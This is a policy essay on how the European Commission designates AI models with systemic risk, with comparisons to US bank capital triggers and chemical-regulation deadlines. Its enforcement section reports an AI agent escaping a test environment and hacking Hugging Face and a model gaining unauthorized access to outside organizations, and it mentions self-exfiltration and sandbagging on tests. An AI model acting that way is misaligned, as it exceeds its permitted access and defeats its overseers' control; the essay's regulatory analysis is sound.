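The Commission "may designate" a model as presenting systemic risks, under the European Commission's *Article 52*, on the basis of criteria in an annex to the Act. Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 13 Criteria for the Designation of General-Purpose AI models*, a law firm's copy of that annex, lists seven:

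- the number of parameters
- the quality or size of the training data
- the computation used in training, which cost, time or energy use can also indicate
- the kinds of input and output, such as text, images or biological sequences
- benchmark results and other evaluations, including how autonomous the model is and what tools it can use
- its reach in the EU market, which the law presumes to be high once 10,000 European business users have registered
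- the number of registered end users.

The Commission must take all seven into account, but the annex gives them no weights and sets no passing score.

Under Article 52, the Commission may also designate models whose developers should have notified it and did not, and it may fine those developers. These designations enforce the compute threshold and take much less judgement. Outsiders should be able to see both kinds of designation, because the Commission must publish an up-to-date list of systemic-risk models, while protecting trade secrets.

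Suspicion can come from a panel of independent scientists or from the Commission's own staff in the AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models. The panel can formally warn the AI Office by sending a reasoned notice called a qualified alert. According to the European Commission's *Article 90*, the panel "may" send one if it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level, or that it meets the conditions for systemic-risk status. The Commission "may" then use its investigative powers. Article 52 mentions only alerts about concrete, identifiable risks as a path to designation, but this matters little because the Commission can also designate a model on its own initiative.

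### An invented model, from suspicion to designation

Suppose a company sells a model called Heron in the EU. Heron has 40 billion parameters, and training it on 10 trillion tokens took 2.4 × 10^24 operations. A larger model generated some of that data, which took another 0.6 × 10^24 operations. The total is 3 × 10^24, less than a third of the threshold. The company does not have to count the 5 × 10^25 operations used to train the larger model. On public tests Heron does as well as several models above the threshold, and 12,000 European businesses have registered to use it.

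The company has the ordinary duties of a developer of general-purpose AI, such as publishing a summary of its training data. It does not have to tell the Commission how capable Heron is. On one reading, Article 52 requires every developer whose model has high-impact capabilities to notify the Commission. The Commission reads it more narrowly in its guidelines, under which only crossing a compute threshold triggers the duty unless the Commission adds other benchmarks.

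Somebody therefore has to notice Heron. A member of the scientific panel might compare the test scores and become suspicious. The panel works under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025), which lets members start preparing an alert at any time but does not require them to. The regulation provides pay only for tasks that the AI Office has requested. If no member takes up the case, the panel's involvement ends.

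The member would like to see Heron's internal test results, which only the company has. To ask for them, the member must be a rapporteur, the person in charge of a task. The panel's secretariat, which the AI Office runs jointly with the Commission's research center, appoints rapporteurs. At least a third of the panel, or 20 of its 60 members, must then authorize the request, and the rapporteur must show that the task is impossible without the information. The AI Office has two weeks to process a complete request. It may refuse if it thinks the request unnecessary or disproportionate, but it must give reasons. If it agrees, the Commission still has to issue the request. If any of these steps fails, the panel would have to rely on public evidence.

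Sending the alert takes a simple majority of all members, so 31 of the 60 must support it for Heron's case to proceed. Abstaining or missing the vote has the same effect as voting against, unless the panel's rules of procedure treat silence as consent.

With 31 votes, the alert goes to the AI Office, which has two weeks to decide whether to act. If the office asks the panel for more information, the two weeks start only once the alert is complete. The office may then open an inquiry or close the alert. The regulation does not require it to give reasons for closing an alert, although it must give reasons for refusing an information request.

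If the AI Office continues, it must first inform the AI Board, which represents the member states. It may then demand documents and test Heron, or have outside experts do so. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) allows it to ask for as much access as the company's own employees have, including to the model's weights, and to make the company switch off logs that would record the testers' actions. The AI Office can still let the inquiry lapse, because Article 52 sets no deadline for an inquiry to lead to a decision on designation.

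Finally, the Commission considers the seven criteria. Heron seems to be a leading model based on its test scores and business users, but a modest one based on its parameters and training compute. Even if the Commission concludes that Heron is equivalent to the models above the line, it "may" designate Heron but has no duty to. If it does, the stricter obligations begin when the company learns of the decision. The company can challenge the decision in the EU courts. After six months, it can also ask the Commission to reassess Heron, but only for reasons that have arisen since the designation.

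The Commission could have skipped most of these steps, because an AI Office employee who read the same test scores could have started an inquiry without a vote by the panel. An alert is most useful when the AI Office has overlooked a model or is reluctant to examine it, but the AI Office also decides what happens to the alert.

### The first year without enforcement

The Commission could designate models from August 2, 2025, but for the next year it could not enforce the obligations that designation would bring. It stated in its guidelines that the obligations still applied during that year. It also assured developers that the AI Office would take a "collaborative, staged, and proportionate approach", help companies that expected difficulties, and give particular consideration to those releasing their first systemic-risk model. Companies that joined the Commission's code of practice could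 expect supervisors to focus on whether they followed the code, and possibly lower fines.

None of this was a promise of leniency once enforcement began. There were no fines in the first year because of the Act's timetable, and under the guidelines, the Commission would enforce compliance with fines from August 2, 2026. The one firm concession is also in the Act, which gives developers until August 2, 2027, to bring models into compliance if they put them on the EU market before August 2025.

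This timetable makes the lack of designations in the first year unsurprising. A designated company could have ignored its new obligations for months without facing a fine. The panel also did not exist for most of that year. The Commission invited applications in June 2025 and announced the 60 members on June 1, 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026).

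### What the Commission did from August to December 2026

The Commission's enforcement powers took effect on August 2, 2026. It can now evaluate models, restrict their access to the market, and fine a developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

Two incidents that summer gave it something to investigate. An OpenAI agent escaped from a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorized access to three outside organizations. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face breach from a company blog post, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, an article in the Chinese business outlet Yicai (高, 2026).

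The Commission's public statements became sharper in September. On September 11, its spokesman Thomas Regnier said that developers should "get their house in order" and that the Commission could recall a model in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). Five days later, Commission President Ursula von der Leyen called for pacing the most advanced models (Euronews, 2026, *EU's von der Leyen calls for pacing frontier AI models*).

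On October 9, Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president in charge of technology, told a special meeting of the scientific panel that the first formal information requests had gone to developers of the most advanced models. OpenAI and Anthropic were among the recipients. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that both had already handed over documents voluntarily, but that the AI Office judged these insufficient.

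The Act may not cover what happened. Its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models that developers use only for research, development or prototyping before release, and lawyers argue that the Act therefore does not apply to testing. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised the same doubt. The Commission's guidelines suggest that the Act does apply, at least to models that a company intends to sell. They treat a model's life as beginning with its main training run, and they count cyberattacks and a model copying its own parameters out of the company's control among the serious incidents that a developer must report.

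In November the Commission asked both companies for more information about how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed as a result. It also asked about reports that newer models are harder to monitor (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

The scientific panel contributed some of these questions. It first met in person on November 23, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. The AI Office reported on its first enforcement actions, and panel members discussed the scope of their early work on cyberattacks, manipulation, weapons and loss of control.

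That account, from November 25, mentions neither a qualified alert nor a designation. The AI Office must inform the AI Board before acting on an alert, and nothing in the published summaries of the Board's November 18 meeting suggests that it had done so. The European Commission's *AI Board holds its tenth meeting* (2026) describes a discussion of technology and policy. Most likely, then, the panel had sent no alert and the Commission had designated no model by judgement. The evidence that there were no designations is stronger, because designations belong on a public list. The panel must publish its opinions and recommendations unless doing so would reveal business secrets or harm the EU's strategic interests, but its rules do not specify whether an alert counts as either.

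The requests to OpenAI and Anthropic show that the Commission will use some of its new powers. They are little evidence of whether it will designate models, because both companies' leading models are almost certainly above the compute threshold already.

### Will the power go unused?

Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament and an ally of von der Leyen, said that enforcement of the Act was "not on the level" he would like. He thought the Commission's working methods were unsuited to such a fast-moving technology, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026). Voss was speaking about enforcement in general. The argument against the designation power is more pessimistic and starts from the number of points at which Heron's case could have stopped.

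Every official step toward Heron's designation was optional. A panel member had to take up the case, a majority had to vote for the alert, the AI Office had to open an inquiry, and the Commission had to designate. A scandal involving Heron would make all of these steps more likely, so their chances are not independent. If they were independent, and each step had a 70 percent chance, Heron would have had only a 24 percent chance of designation. The Commission can also act without the panel, and it has used a similar power before, on Apple's iPadOS.

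The compute presumption is a stronger reply, because the leading models of the largest developers are generally thought to exceed 10^25 operations, so their obligations do not depend on the Commission choosing to designate them. This limits the damage if the Commission never uses its power, but it does not make the Commission more likely to use it. It could even make officials less likely to examine models below the threshold, if they assume that every important model is above it.

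Another premise is that the drawbacks of designation are immediate while its benefits are distant. The company would complain and might sue, or might withdraw the model from Europe, and its customers would notice. If designation prevented a disaster, nobody would know. However, the obligations are fairly mild compared with a ban, which makes it easier to act. Suppose that ignoring a dangerous model would do society 100 units of harm and needlessly designating a safe one would do 1. Officials should then act when the chance that a model is dangerous exceeds about 1 percent. Even if they felt all the harm of a needless designation and only a tenth of the harm of a missed risk, they would act at about 9 percent.

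Public incidents also make some of the benefits of acting more immediate. After the Hugging Face breach, officials could expect criticism for doing nothing. Several civil society groups, joined by two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell, wrote to EU leaders asking for full enforcement, up to fines and removal from the market. But a model like Heron that has done no visible harm would attract little of this pressure, so the Commission might designate such a model only after an incident.

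Officials are also short of staff and information. The AI Office's AI safety unit has only about 40 people, according to a September New York Times article that Uuk summarizes. The staff shortage is less serious because there are few leading developers. The Star's *AI models with systemic risks given pointers on how to comply* (2025) named Google, OpenAI, Meta, Anthropic and Mistral as examples of companies the new rules would cover, which would leave about eight people for each of the five. The panel adds 60 experts, and the Commission can hire others. The Commission has also opened channels for complaints from the public, companies that build on the models, and whistleblowers.

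This reply is more convincing for models above the compute threshold than for those below it. Many more organizations can afford 3 × 10^24 operations than 3 × 10^25, and they do not have to notify the Commission. The Act also exempts many free, open-source models from the requirement to keep technical documentation for the AI Office, unless they are systemic-risk models. The Commission may therefore know least about a model when it most needs to decide whether to designate it. However, anyone can test a model after its release, so officials can often identify an unusually capable one without its developer's help. The open letter calls for enough capacity to check developers' own claims about their compute and test results, which is harder.

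The last premise is that trade pressure will stop the Commission. The US government opposes international regulation of AI, and Trump has called the existential risks of AI a "hoax". According to the New York Times, von der Leyen and her commissioners had not decided by late September whether to regulate more strictly, because doing so could harm the EU economically and geopolitically if other countries did not follow. Fears about competitiveness had already slowed the Act's implementation. Yet the Commission sent formal requests to two of the most prominent American AI companies within months of gaining the power to do so. It has also designated ChatGPT as a very large search engine under the Digital Services Act, which bases that status on the number of users.

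These examples show that the Commission can still act despite American opposition. That opposition might still prevent stronger measures, because an information request is the mildest of the Commission's formal tools and takes little effort to send. Silicon Valley Bank's supervisors also asked for a great deal but then failed to escalate. The pressure may also differ for models below the threshold. If Heron came from a small European company, the Commission would hear less from the US government and more from people who want Europe to have its own AI companies.

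The pessimistic argument is fairly persuasive about a model like Heron that has caused no incident, but much less so about AI enforcement as a whole. The harm from leaving the power unused depends on how many highly capable models stay below the threshold. That number should grow as training becomes more efficient, unless the Commission adds benchmarks that automatically cover such models. The record is too short to settle the question. By early December 2026 the Commission had held its full powers for four months, far less time than the Financial Stability Oversight Council or the British Treasury took to make its first designations.

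### Bills in the US Congress

By December 4, 2026, members of Congress had put forward three major proposals to regulate the most advanced AI models, and none had become law, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. Only Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model, so if the regulator failed to decide, the model would stay off the market. Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable when their models' unintended actions harm others. It would also let the government require limits on how fast capabilities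 grow. Most of the draft's measures would take 18 months to start.

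## Automatic triggers that take the choice away

Congress responded to the thrift crisis by taking away some of the supervisors' discretion. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation Improvement Act of 1991 introduced prompt corrective action, which uses a bank's capital ratios as triggers, measurable conditions that require a set response from the supervisor once they are met. Its stated purpose in the U.S. Code is to resolve banks' problems "at the least possible long-term loss" to the deposit insurance fund.

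### The five capital categories

Regulators measure capital in several ways. The total capital ratio divides a bank's capital by its assets after weighting them for risk, so a government bond counts for less than a business loan. The leverage ratio divides a narrower measure of capital by all the bank's assets, without weighting. One low ratio is enough to put a bank in a lower category.

| Category | Total capital ratio | Leverage ratio | What the law requires |
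|---|---|---|---|
| Well capitalized | 10% or more | 5% or more | Nothing |
| Adequately capitalized | 8% or more | 4% or more | No new brokered deposits without an FDIC waiver |
| Undercapitalized | Below 8% | Below 4% | No dividends; limits on growth, acquisitions and new branches; a plan to restore capital |
| Significantly undercapitalized | Below 6% | Below 3% | All of the above, limits on executives' pay, and at least one stronger measure, such as a forced sale of shares |
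| Critically undercapitalized | Tangible equity of 2% of assets or less | (same test) | A receiver or conservator within 90 days |

To count as well capitalized under the regulations in the eCFR, a bank also needs tier 1 capital (mostly shareholders' equity) equal to 8 percent of risk-weighted assets, and common equity, the strictest form of capital, equal to 6.5 percent. An adequately capitalized bank needs 6 percent and 4.5 percent, according to LegalFix's copy of the rule and the eCFR's *Minimum capital requirements*.

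The basic restrictions on an undercapitalized bank take effect by law, without a decision by its supervisor. The 90-day rule, however, lets the supervisor take another course if the FDIC agrees and they document why it would serve the law's purpose better. After 270 days they must appoint a receiver or conservator unless they certify that the bank is viable and not expected to fail.

### One bank's fall through the categories

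A hypothetical bank has $1 billion in assets and $60 million of capital, all of it tangible equity. Its property loans go bad in stages, and at each stage its other ratios put it in the same category as its leverage ratio.

| | Assets ($ million) | Capital ($ million) | Leverage ratio | Category |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 1,000 | 60 | 6.0% | Well capitalized |
| After losing 15 | 985 | 45 | 4.6% | Adequately capitalized |
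| After losing 12 more | 973 | 33 | 3.4% | Undercapitalized |
| After losing 10 more | 963 | 23 | 2.4% | Significantly undercapitalized |
| After losing 5 more | 958 | 18 | 1.9% | Critically undercapitalized |

Once a bank is no longer well capitalized, it needs the FDIC's permission to take brokered deposits. Brokers place these deposits with banks that pay high rates, so a weak bank can use them to grow quickly. Once the bank is no longer even adequately capitalized, it must stop paying dividends and generally has 45 days to submit a plan to restore its capital. It cannot grow until its supervisor accepts the plan, and any company that controls the bank must guarantee the plan, up to 5 percent of the bank's assets.

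After the third loss, the supervisor must choose at least one stronger measure, such as ordering the bank to raise capital, merge, shrink or replace its managers. The 90-day period begins after the fourth loss.

The bank has lost $42 million, about 4 percent of its original assets, and this has taken it from the top category to the bottom. According to its accounts it still has $18 million of capital, about 2 percent of its assets, so the insurer should lose nothing by closing it if the accounts are nearly right. But if the assets are worth 10 percent less than the accounts show, they will bring in $862 million against debts of $940 million, leaving a gap of $78 million.

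### How the triggers performed after 2007

Few banks failed in the decade before 2007, so the financial crisis was the first serious test of prompt corrective action. GAO's *Bank Regulation* (2011) followed all 569 banks that fell into the bottom three capital categories between January 2006 and September 2010. By the end of that period, 270 had failed and 223 were still undercapitalized or on the FDIC's list of problem banks. Another 46 had merged or dissolved at little or no cost to the insurance fund, and only 30 had recovered.

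All 270 failures cost the fund money, with a median loss of 27.7 percent of the bank's assets. Another 25 banks failed without ever falling into the bottom three categories, and their median loss was 29.1 percent. After GAO allowed for differences in the banks' condition, prompt corrective action appeared to reduce losses by 1 to 3 percentage points, but the reduction was not statistically significant.

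This comparison cannot measure the law's full effect, because it leaves out banks that raised capital early to avoid the restrictions. FDIC officials told GAO that banks often hold extra capital for this reason. With only 25 banks in one group, a modest benefit would also be hard to detect. But Congress wanted supervisors to act while banks still had capital to absorb their own losses, and a typical loss of more than a quarter of assets is far from that goal.

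In *Evaluation of Prompt Regulatory Action Implementation* (2011), the inspectors general of the FDIC, Treasury and Federal Reserve examined whether supervisors had obeyed the law. They sampled 111 of the 489 banks that became undercapitalized between January 2006 and March 2010, and 118 of the 679 problem banks that did not. They also read reviews of 120 bank failures.

GAO found that supervisors had generally done what the law required. Of 117 critically undercapitalized banks, they closed 105 within 90 days and the other 12 within 129 days. By contrast, insolvent thrifts in the 1980s had often stayed open for years. Federal officials told GAO that the rule also helped state regulators resist pressure to keep banks open, and that advance notice of a closure led to higher bids because possible buyers had time to study the bank.

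Failures were still expensive under prompt closure. The inspectors general put the cost of 325 failures at $82.4 billion. Losses on failed commercial banks rose from 11 percent of their assets between 1980 and 1994 to 25 percent in the later crisis, while the rate for thrifts stayed at about 25 percent. FDIC officials warned that the later figures were estimates that could change over five to ten years. The later crisis was also more sudden, so the increase does not show that the triggers made losses worse.

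Failed banks' accounts had badly overstated what their assets would fetch. In a sample of 190 failures, outside valuers priced the assets at a median of 36 percent below their recorded value. Those valuations were for an immediate sale in a depressed market, and owners who could wait might have received more. But even a discount half that size would have been many times larger than a 2 percent cushion.

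Reported capital also fell very late. Among 108 of the failed banks, 45 entered only one of the bottom three categories, and 20 of those fell straight from adequately capitalized or better to critically undercapitalized. The median failed bank became undercapitalized 107 days before it closed. Under the usual timetable, a bank has 45 days to write its recovery plan and its supervisor has 60 to consider it, so 105 of the 107 days could pass before the plan began.

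Examiners gave the median failed bank an overall rating of 4 or 5 275 days before it closed, more than five months before its capital set off a trigger. But they did not consistently act on what they knew. Half of the 60 banks in GAO's sample that failed between January 2008 and June 2009 received no enforcement action until their last 180 days. Among later failures, the share was 22 percent.

### The remaining cost of delay

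Cole and White (2017), in *When time is not on our side*, estimated the savings from closing failing banks earlier. For 433 commercial banks that the FDIC closed between 2007 and 2014, they compared the actual cost with the cost under a stricter closure rule, which keeps the 2 percent threshold but applies it to alternative measures of capital. On average, the banks fell below the threshold on these measures 12 to 18 months before they closed, according to Florida Atlantic University, where Cole works.

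The delay could have cost as much as $18.5 billion, or 37 percent of the $49.8 billion that the FDIC expected the closures to cost. Like the Congressional Budget Office's estimate for thrifts, this figure covers only institutions that failed.

The nonperforming asset coverage ratio compares a bank's financial cushion with its bad loans. Kupiec (2016), in *Fixing prompt corrective action*, recommends it as an early warning that depositors could also follow. A House bill to replace the Dodd-Frank Act called for a GAO study of whether the ratio should replace the existing ones.

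Cole and White found costly delay in a period when supervisors almost always met the 90-day deadline. Both findings can be true because the deadline runs from the day a bank's official capital falls to 2 percent, which may be long after the bank has become economically insolvent.

### What a capital ratio leaves out

A trigger responds only to what it measures. GAO reported in 2024 that Silicon Valley Bank's parent had common equity of 12 percent of its risk-weighted assets at the end of 2022, above the average for banks of its size. Signature Bank had 10 percent. Neither bank was close to the first capital trigger, and both failed within three months. The ratios left out most of the fall in the value of Silicon Valley Bank's bonds and could not measure how quickly uninsured depositors might leave.

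Supervisors also keep a good deal of discretion because they influence when a bank records its losses. The inspectors general found that about half of the worst-rated banks that the FDIC supervised had to make material corrections to their financial reports between 2008 and November 2010. Most of these corrections resulted from examinations, usually because a bank had set aside too little for bad loans.

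In the earlier example, suppose an examiner visits when the bank has $33 million of capital and makes it recognize $15 million more in losses. The bank's capital ratio drops to 1.9 percent, and it has to close within 90 days. If the examiner instead accepts the managers' optimistic estimates, the bank stays merely undercapitalized. An official who is reluctant to close the bank can therefore be lenient about the loans and keep it open without breaking the 90-day rule.

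Supervisors can act before capital falls by moving a bank down a category if it is in an unsafe condition or persists in unsafe practices. They must first give the bank notice and a chance for a hearing. During the period the inspectors general studied, only the OCC used this power, and it did so twice.

Banks also change their behavior to meet the thresholds. Some hold more capital to stay clear of them, which is a benefit. But a bank can also improve its ratio without becoming safer. If it has $38 million of capital and $965 million in assets, its leverage ratio is 3.9 percent and it is undercapitalized. By selling $25 million of its best loans at their recorded value and repaying depositors, it can raise the ratio to just over 4 percent and escape the restrictions while keeping all its bad loans.

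### Triggers based on other warning signs

GAO first proposed a series of "tripwires" as a remedy in 1991, before Congress passed the law. The earliest would be triggered by unsafe practices at banks that still looked healthy. Congress adopted part of the idea. Alongside the capital triggers, it told regulators to write numerical standards for banks' asset quality and earnings, and to act against banks that missed them.

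Those standards never took effect as planned. In 1994, after complaints about the burden on banks, Congress dropped the requirement for numerical standards and let the agencies issue guidelines instead. The agencies wrote broad principles and seldom used the provision to enforce them. The OCC demanded compliance plans from 21 banks between January 2006 and March 2010. FDIC officials told GAO that they had used the provision to escalate a concern only three times between January 2018 and early 2024.

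In 2011, GAO tested whether other measures would have given better warning. It built a statistical model from capital, earnings, bad loans, easily sold securities and unstable funding, and added a measure of how concentrated each bank's lending was in a few sectors. Bad loans had the largest effect of those GAO highlighted. An average bank had a 2.8 percent chance of failing within a year, compared with 7.8 percent for a bank whose share of bad loans was one standard deviation higher.

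The model did especially well on banks that the capital triggers missed. Using data from early 2008, it estimated an average one-year failure risk of about 20 percent for banks that later failed without ever becoming undercapitalized, compared with 3 percent for healthy banks.

At a 20 percent risk of failure, about four out of five such banks would survive the year. Under the decision rule used earlier, acting at that risk is justified only if a missed failure does more than four times as much harm as a needless action. A temporary limit on growth would often pass this test, but closure usually would not. Early triggers therefore suit mild measures, and severe measures should wait for stronger evidence.

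GAO recommended that regulators consider such triggers, and 18 of the 29 experts it surveyed thought adding one would make the system more effective. The agencies agreed to look into the idea and set up a working group, but decided not to ask Congress for a change. The FDIC argued that these triggers seemed more likely than capital ratios to have unintended consequences. Its officials later added that the warning signs of past crises might not apply to the next one, and that the public might see a trigger as a restriction on lending. They also conceded that the cost would be low and that such triggers would help banks avoid the mistakes behind the 2023 failures.

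The Federal Reserve gave a weaker explanation. Its officials told GAO that they had not carefully considered the advantages and disadvantages. In a related dispute over their internal procedures, though, they defended discretion, arguing that specific criteria would leave examiners little room to respond to new kinds of risk. The inspectors general had heard another practical objection in 2011, that banks would quickly find ways around any bright-line rule.

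These objections are good reasons to keep discretion alongside a trigger, but weaker reasons to have no early trigger at all. An examiner who must act when bad loans reach a certain level can still act sooner on other evidence.

After the 2023 failures, GAO took the proposal to Congress in March 2024, asking it to consider requiring triggers not based on capital. Congress had not acted on the request by February 2026, according to GAO's record of its recommendations. GAO had also asked the Federal Reserve to write measurable criteria for escalation, and on August 7, 2026, Federal Reserve staff said they were still evaluating their procedures.

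Congress had already ordered a version of these triggers for the largest firms, but even a mandatory trigger can depend on an agency choosing to write the rule. Section 166 of the Dodd-Frank Act requires the Federal Reserve to set early remediation standards for large bank holding companies, using forward-looking measures as well as capital. The Federal Reserve proposed a rule in 2012 but had not finalized it by November 2024, when GAO reported on it again. Officials said that other rules served much of the same purpose, though they acknowledged that substantive parts of the section had not been implemented.

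### What a good trigger needs

The banking record suggests that a trigger should rest on a measure that is available to officials early, hard for firms to manipulate, and closely tied to the harm. These aims conflict. Capital is closely tied to the insurer's losses because it absorbs a bank's losses before the insurer does, but it falls late and depends on how honestly the bank values its loans.

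The inspectors general called asset growth a clear candidate for a firm standard. Silicon Valley Bank's assets grew by 198 percent from 2019 to 2021 and Signature's by 134 percent, compared with a median of 33 percent at 19 similar banks, according to GAO. A trigger set at 50 percent growth over two years would have flagged both by the end of 2021, before interest rates rose, and neither bank could have hidden its growth for long. But many fast-growing banks are sound, so a growth trigger should lead to a closer examination or a temporary limit.

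A liquidity trigger could have required action at Silicon Valley Bank in August 2022, but by then the bank could no longer sell its bonds without a large loss. The trigger also depended on the bank's own stress test, whose assumptions its managers soon changed. To make the trigger reliable, regulators would have had to set those assumptions themselves.

### Training compute, test results and incident counts

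The same three requirements apply to triggers for AI models, such as the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations in training. The amount of training compute is known unusually early and is harder to manipulate than an accounting estimate. But a developer can stay below the threshold through distillation, as in the Heron example, or by using less computation in training and more when the model answers questions.

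The main weakness of a compute trigger is that compute is only loosely connected to harm, and the connection weakens over time. Suppose better methods each year halve the computation needed for a given ability. A dangerous ability that takes 4 × 10^25 operations today would take 10^25 in two years and 5 × 10^24 in three. A fixed threshold would then miss new models with the same ability.

Capability tests measure something closer to the harm than compute estimates do. For example, a test of whether a model can break into a protected computer network measures something officials fear. The results come later than a compute estimate but can still be available before release.

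Test scores also depend heavily on the tester. A model might complete 30 percent of a set of hacking tasks on its first attempt and 50 percent with better tools and more time. If the trigger is 40 percent, whoever chooses the test conditions decides whether it applies, much as an examiner has discretion over bad loans. A developer that runs its own tests has the same reason for optimism as a banker valuing loans, so a regulator would need to specify the tools, time and number of attempts, or have outsiders run the tests. It would also have to keep the questions secret and replace them regularly, since developers could train a model to do well or badly on a familiar test.

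Incident counts are the most direct evidence of harm, but they are available only after harm has occurred. A developer can also lower its count easily by not looking for incidents. Suppose one developer has 10 incidents and detects and reports nine of them, while another has 30 and detects and reports six. A trigger set at eight reported incidents would penalize the first developer, which is both safer and more careful. Counts also rise with the number of users, and they give no warning of a rare disaster that has never happened.

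Single incidents make better triggers than incident totals. A rule could require an outside investigation after one serious event, such as a model gaining unauthorized access to another organization's systems, whatever the developer's record. Penalizing developers more heavily for concealing an incident than for having one would reduce their incentive not to look for incidents.

| Trigger | When it is available | How a developer could avoid it | A response that fits |
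|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Before training | Distillation, or more computation after training | Notify the regulator and test the model |
| Capability test | During or after training | Weak testing, or training on the test | Add safeguards before release |
| Serious incident | After something has gone wrong | Failing to detect or report it | Outside investigation, and restrictions if needed |

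The responses in the table become stricter as the evidence improves, because a stricter measure needs a higher probability of danger to justify it. High training compute alone could easily justify a duty to notify the regulator, but it would rarely justify a ban.

No set of triggers would cover every dangerous model, because officials cannot write a test for an ability they haven't thought of. In the EU's system for AI, the Commission's discretion is the backstop for models that the compute trigger misses. American bank supervision works in the opposite order. Supervisors are supposed to use their discretion first, and prompt corrective action is the backstop if they fail to. If the Commission doesn't use its discretion, no later trigger forces it to act.

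## Deadlines, duties to explain and outside scrutiny

A trigger takes a decision away from officials. Lawmakers can instead leave them free to decide but make it harder for them to stay silent. They can set a deadline, demand written reasons for doing nothing, move the decision to people further from the firm, or order an outside review after a disaster. Under the decision rule, officials wait too long when they feel little of the harm from a missed risk, and most of these devices are meant to make them feel more of it.

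### Toxic chemicals before and after 2016

The Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 let the EPA restrict any chemical that posed an unreasonable risk, but it set no timetable for examining the tens of thousands already in use. By 2013 the agency had restricted five chemicals or groups of chemicals, according to GAO's *Chemical Regulation*. The EPA often lacked the data to do more, because it had to show that a chemical posed certain risks before it could make companies supply information. EPA officials told GAO that the high legal standard for proving unreasonable risk generally discouraged them from restricting chemicals.

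A lawsuit made the EPA more reluctant to use its power to restrict chemicals. The agency banned most asbestos products in 1989, but a federal appeals court overturned most of the ban two years later. Latham & Watkins' *Toxic Substances Control Act in Transition* links that defeat to the low priority the agency afterwards gave the power and to Congress's decision to rewrite the law in 2016.

The new version sets deadlines. Once the EPA designates a chemical as high priority, it has three years to evaluate the risk, with a possible six-month extension. If it finds an unreasonable risk, it must propose restrictions within one year and make them final within two. Congress also dropped a requirement to choose the least burdensome restriction and made it easier to order tests, so what followed was not due to the deadlines alone.

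The EPA restricted ten chemicals in the next eight years, twice as many as in the previous forty. Congress had told it to deal quickly with five of them, persistent chemicals that build up in living things. EPA's *Regulation of Chemicals under Section 6(a) of the Toxic Substances Control Act* dates the first rules on these five to December 2020. In 2024 the agency restricted five more, including chrysotile asbestos and the solvent methylene chloride.

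The EPA also missed nearly every deadline. The EPA Office of Inspector General's *Lack of Planning Risks EPA's Ability to Meet Toxic Substances Control Act* (2020) reported that the agency had not finished its first ten evaluations by the legal deadline of June 19, 2020. GAO's *EPA Chemical Reviews* (2023) found that the agency had planned those reviews on time but missed all but one of the later deadlines for them. The agency completed its evaluation of one group of flame retardants in September 2020 and had to propose a rule within a year. Beveridge & Diamond's *TSCA Mid-Year Update* (2026) reported that it still had not published a proposal in June 2026.

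The EPA says its main problem is a shortage of staff. A deadline doesn't add staff or produce evidence that will hold up in court. In September 2026 a federal appeals court threw out the 2024 methylene chloride rule because the agency had not supported its risk assessment with substantial evidence (Bergeson (2026), in *The East Fork Decision*). Another court had sent back a flame retardant rule in May because the EPA lacked evidence for leaving some sources of exposure unregulated. Officials can also postpone a finished rule, as the EPA did in July when it delayed worker-protection requirements for two chemicals (Borst (2026), in *EPA pushes back safety requirements for 2 chemicals*).

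Congress also changed the default for new chemicals. Before 2016, a company could start production if the EPA raised no objection within 90 days. Now it has to wait until the agency reaches a decision on the chemical's safety. From 2017 to 2022, the EPA typically completed fewer than 10 percent of these reviews within 90 days, and in June 2026 it had a backlog of 571 submissions. Companies could have started making many of those chemicals under the old default. Delay now keeps an unreviewed chemical off the market and gives its maker a reason to press for a decision, though the public may wait longer for safer substitutes.

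### Deadlines with and without a consequence

The EPA's record is not unusual. *Study: Agencies miss rulemaking deadlines half the time*, from the free-market R Street Institute, estimates that federal agencies met fewer than half of the deadlines set by Congress between 1995 and 2014, missing more than 1,400. They met nearly 80 percent of court-ordered deadlines. Judges can punish officials who disobey, but agencies also negotiate many of these deadlines in settlements and can hold out for dates they expect to meet. They may still fall behind. The EPA agreed in court to finish eleven chemical evaluations in 2026 and had completed one by the end of June.

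Gersen and O'Connell (2008), in *Deadlines in Administrative Law*, found that deadlines speed agencies up, but only modestly. They also found that agencies move staff from work without a deadline to work with one, and are more likely to issue "interim final" rules, which skip the usual round of public comment before a rule takes effect. Rushing may also lead to worse decisions.

Congress can strengthen a deadline by deciding in advance what happens if the agency misses it. The R Street Institute (2018) lists these "hammer" provisions among the common constraints on agencies. A 1984 law set dates after which companies could not put untreated hazardous waste in the ground unless the EPA had set treatment standards. Companies that produced waste therefore needed the EPA to finish the standards, and it issued the last large set on the day of the final deadline, in May 1990. The risk is that a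 missed deadline triggers a ban that nobody thinks sensible.

### Australia's "why not litigate?"

Australia tried to make suing the default for its corporate regulator, the Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC), which had often negotiated with banks that broke the law. In 2018 Kenneth Hayne, a former judge who led a public inquiry into the financial industry, criticized this habit and proposed that ASIC start from the question "why not litigate?" Staff who believed that a bank had broken the law would then have to justify settling instead of suing. ASIC adopted the approach that October, according to Insurance News' *Dissecting ASIC's enforcement approach after conspicuous omission*.

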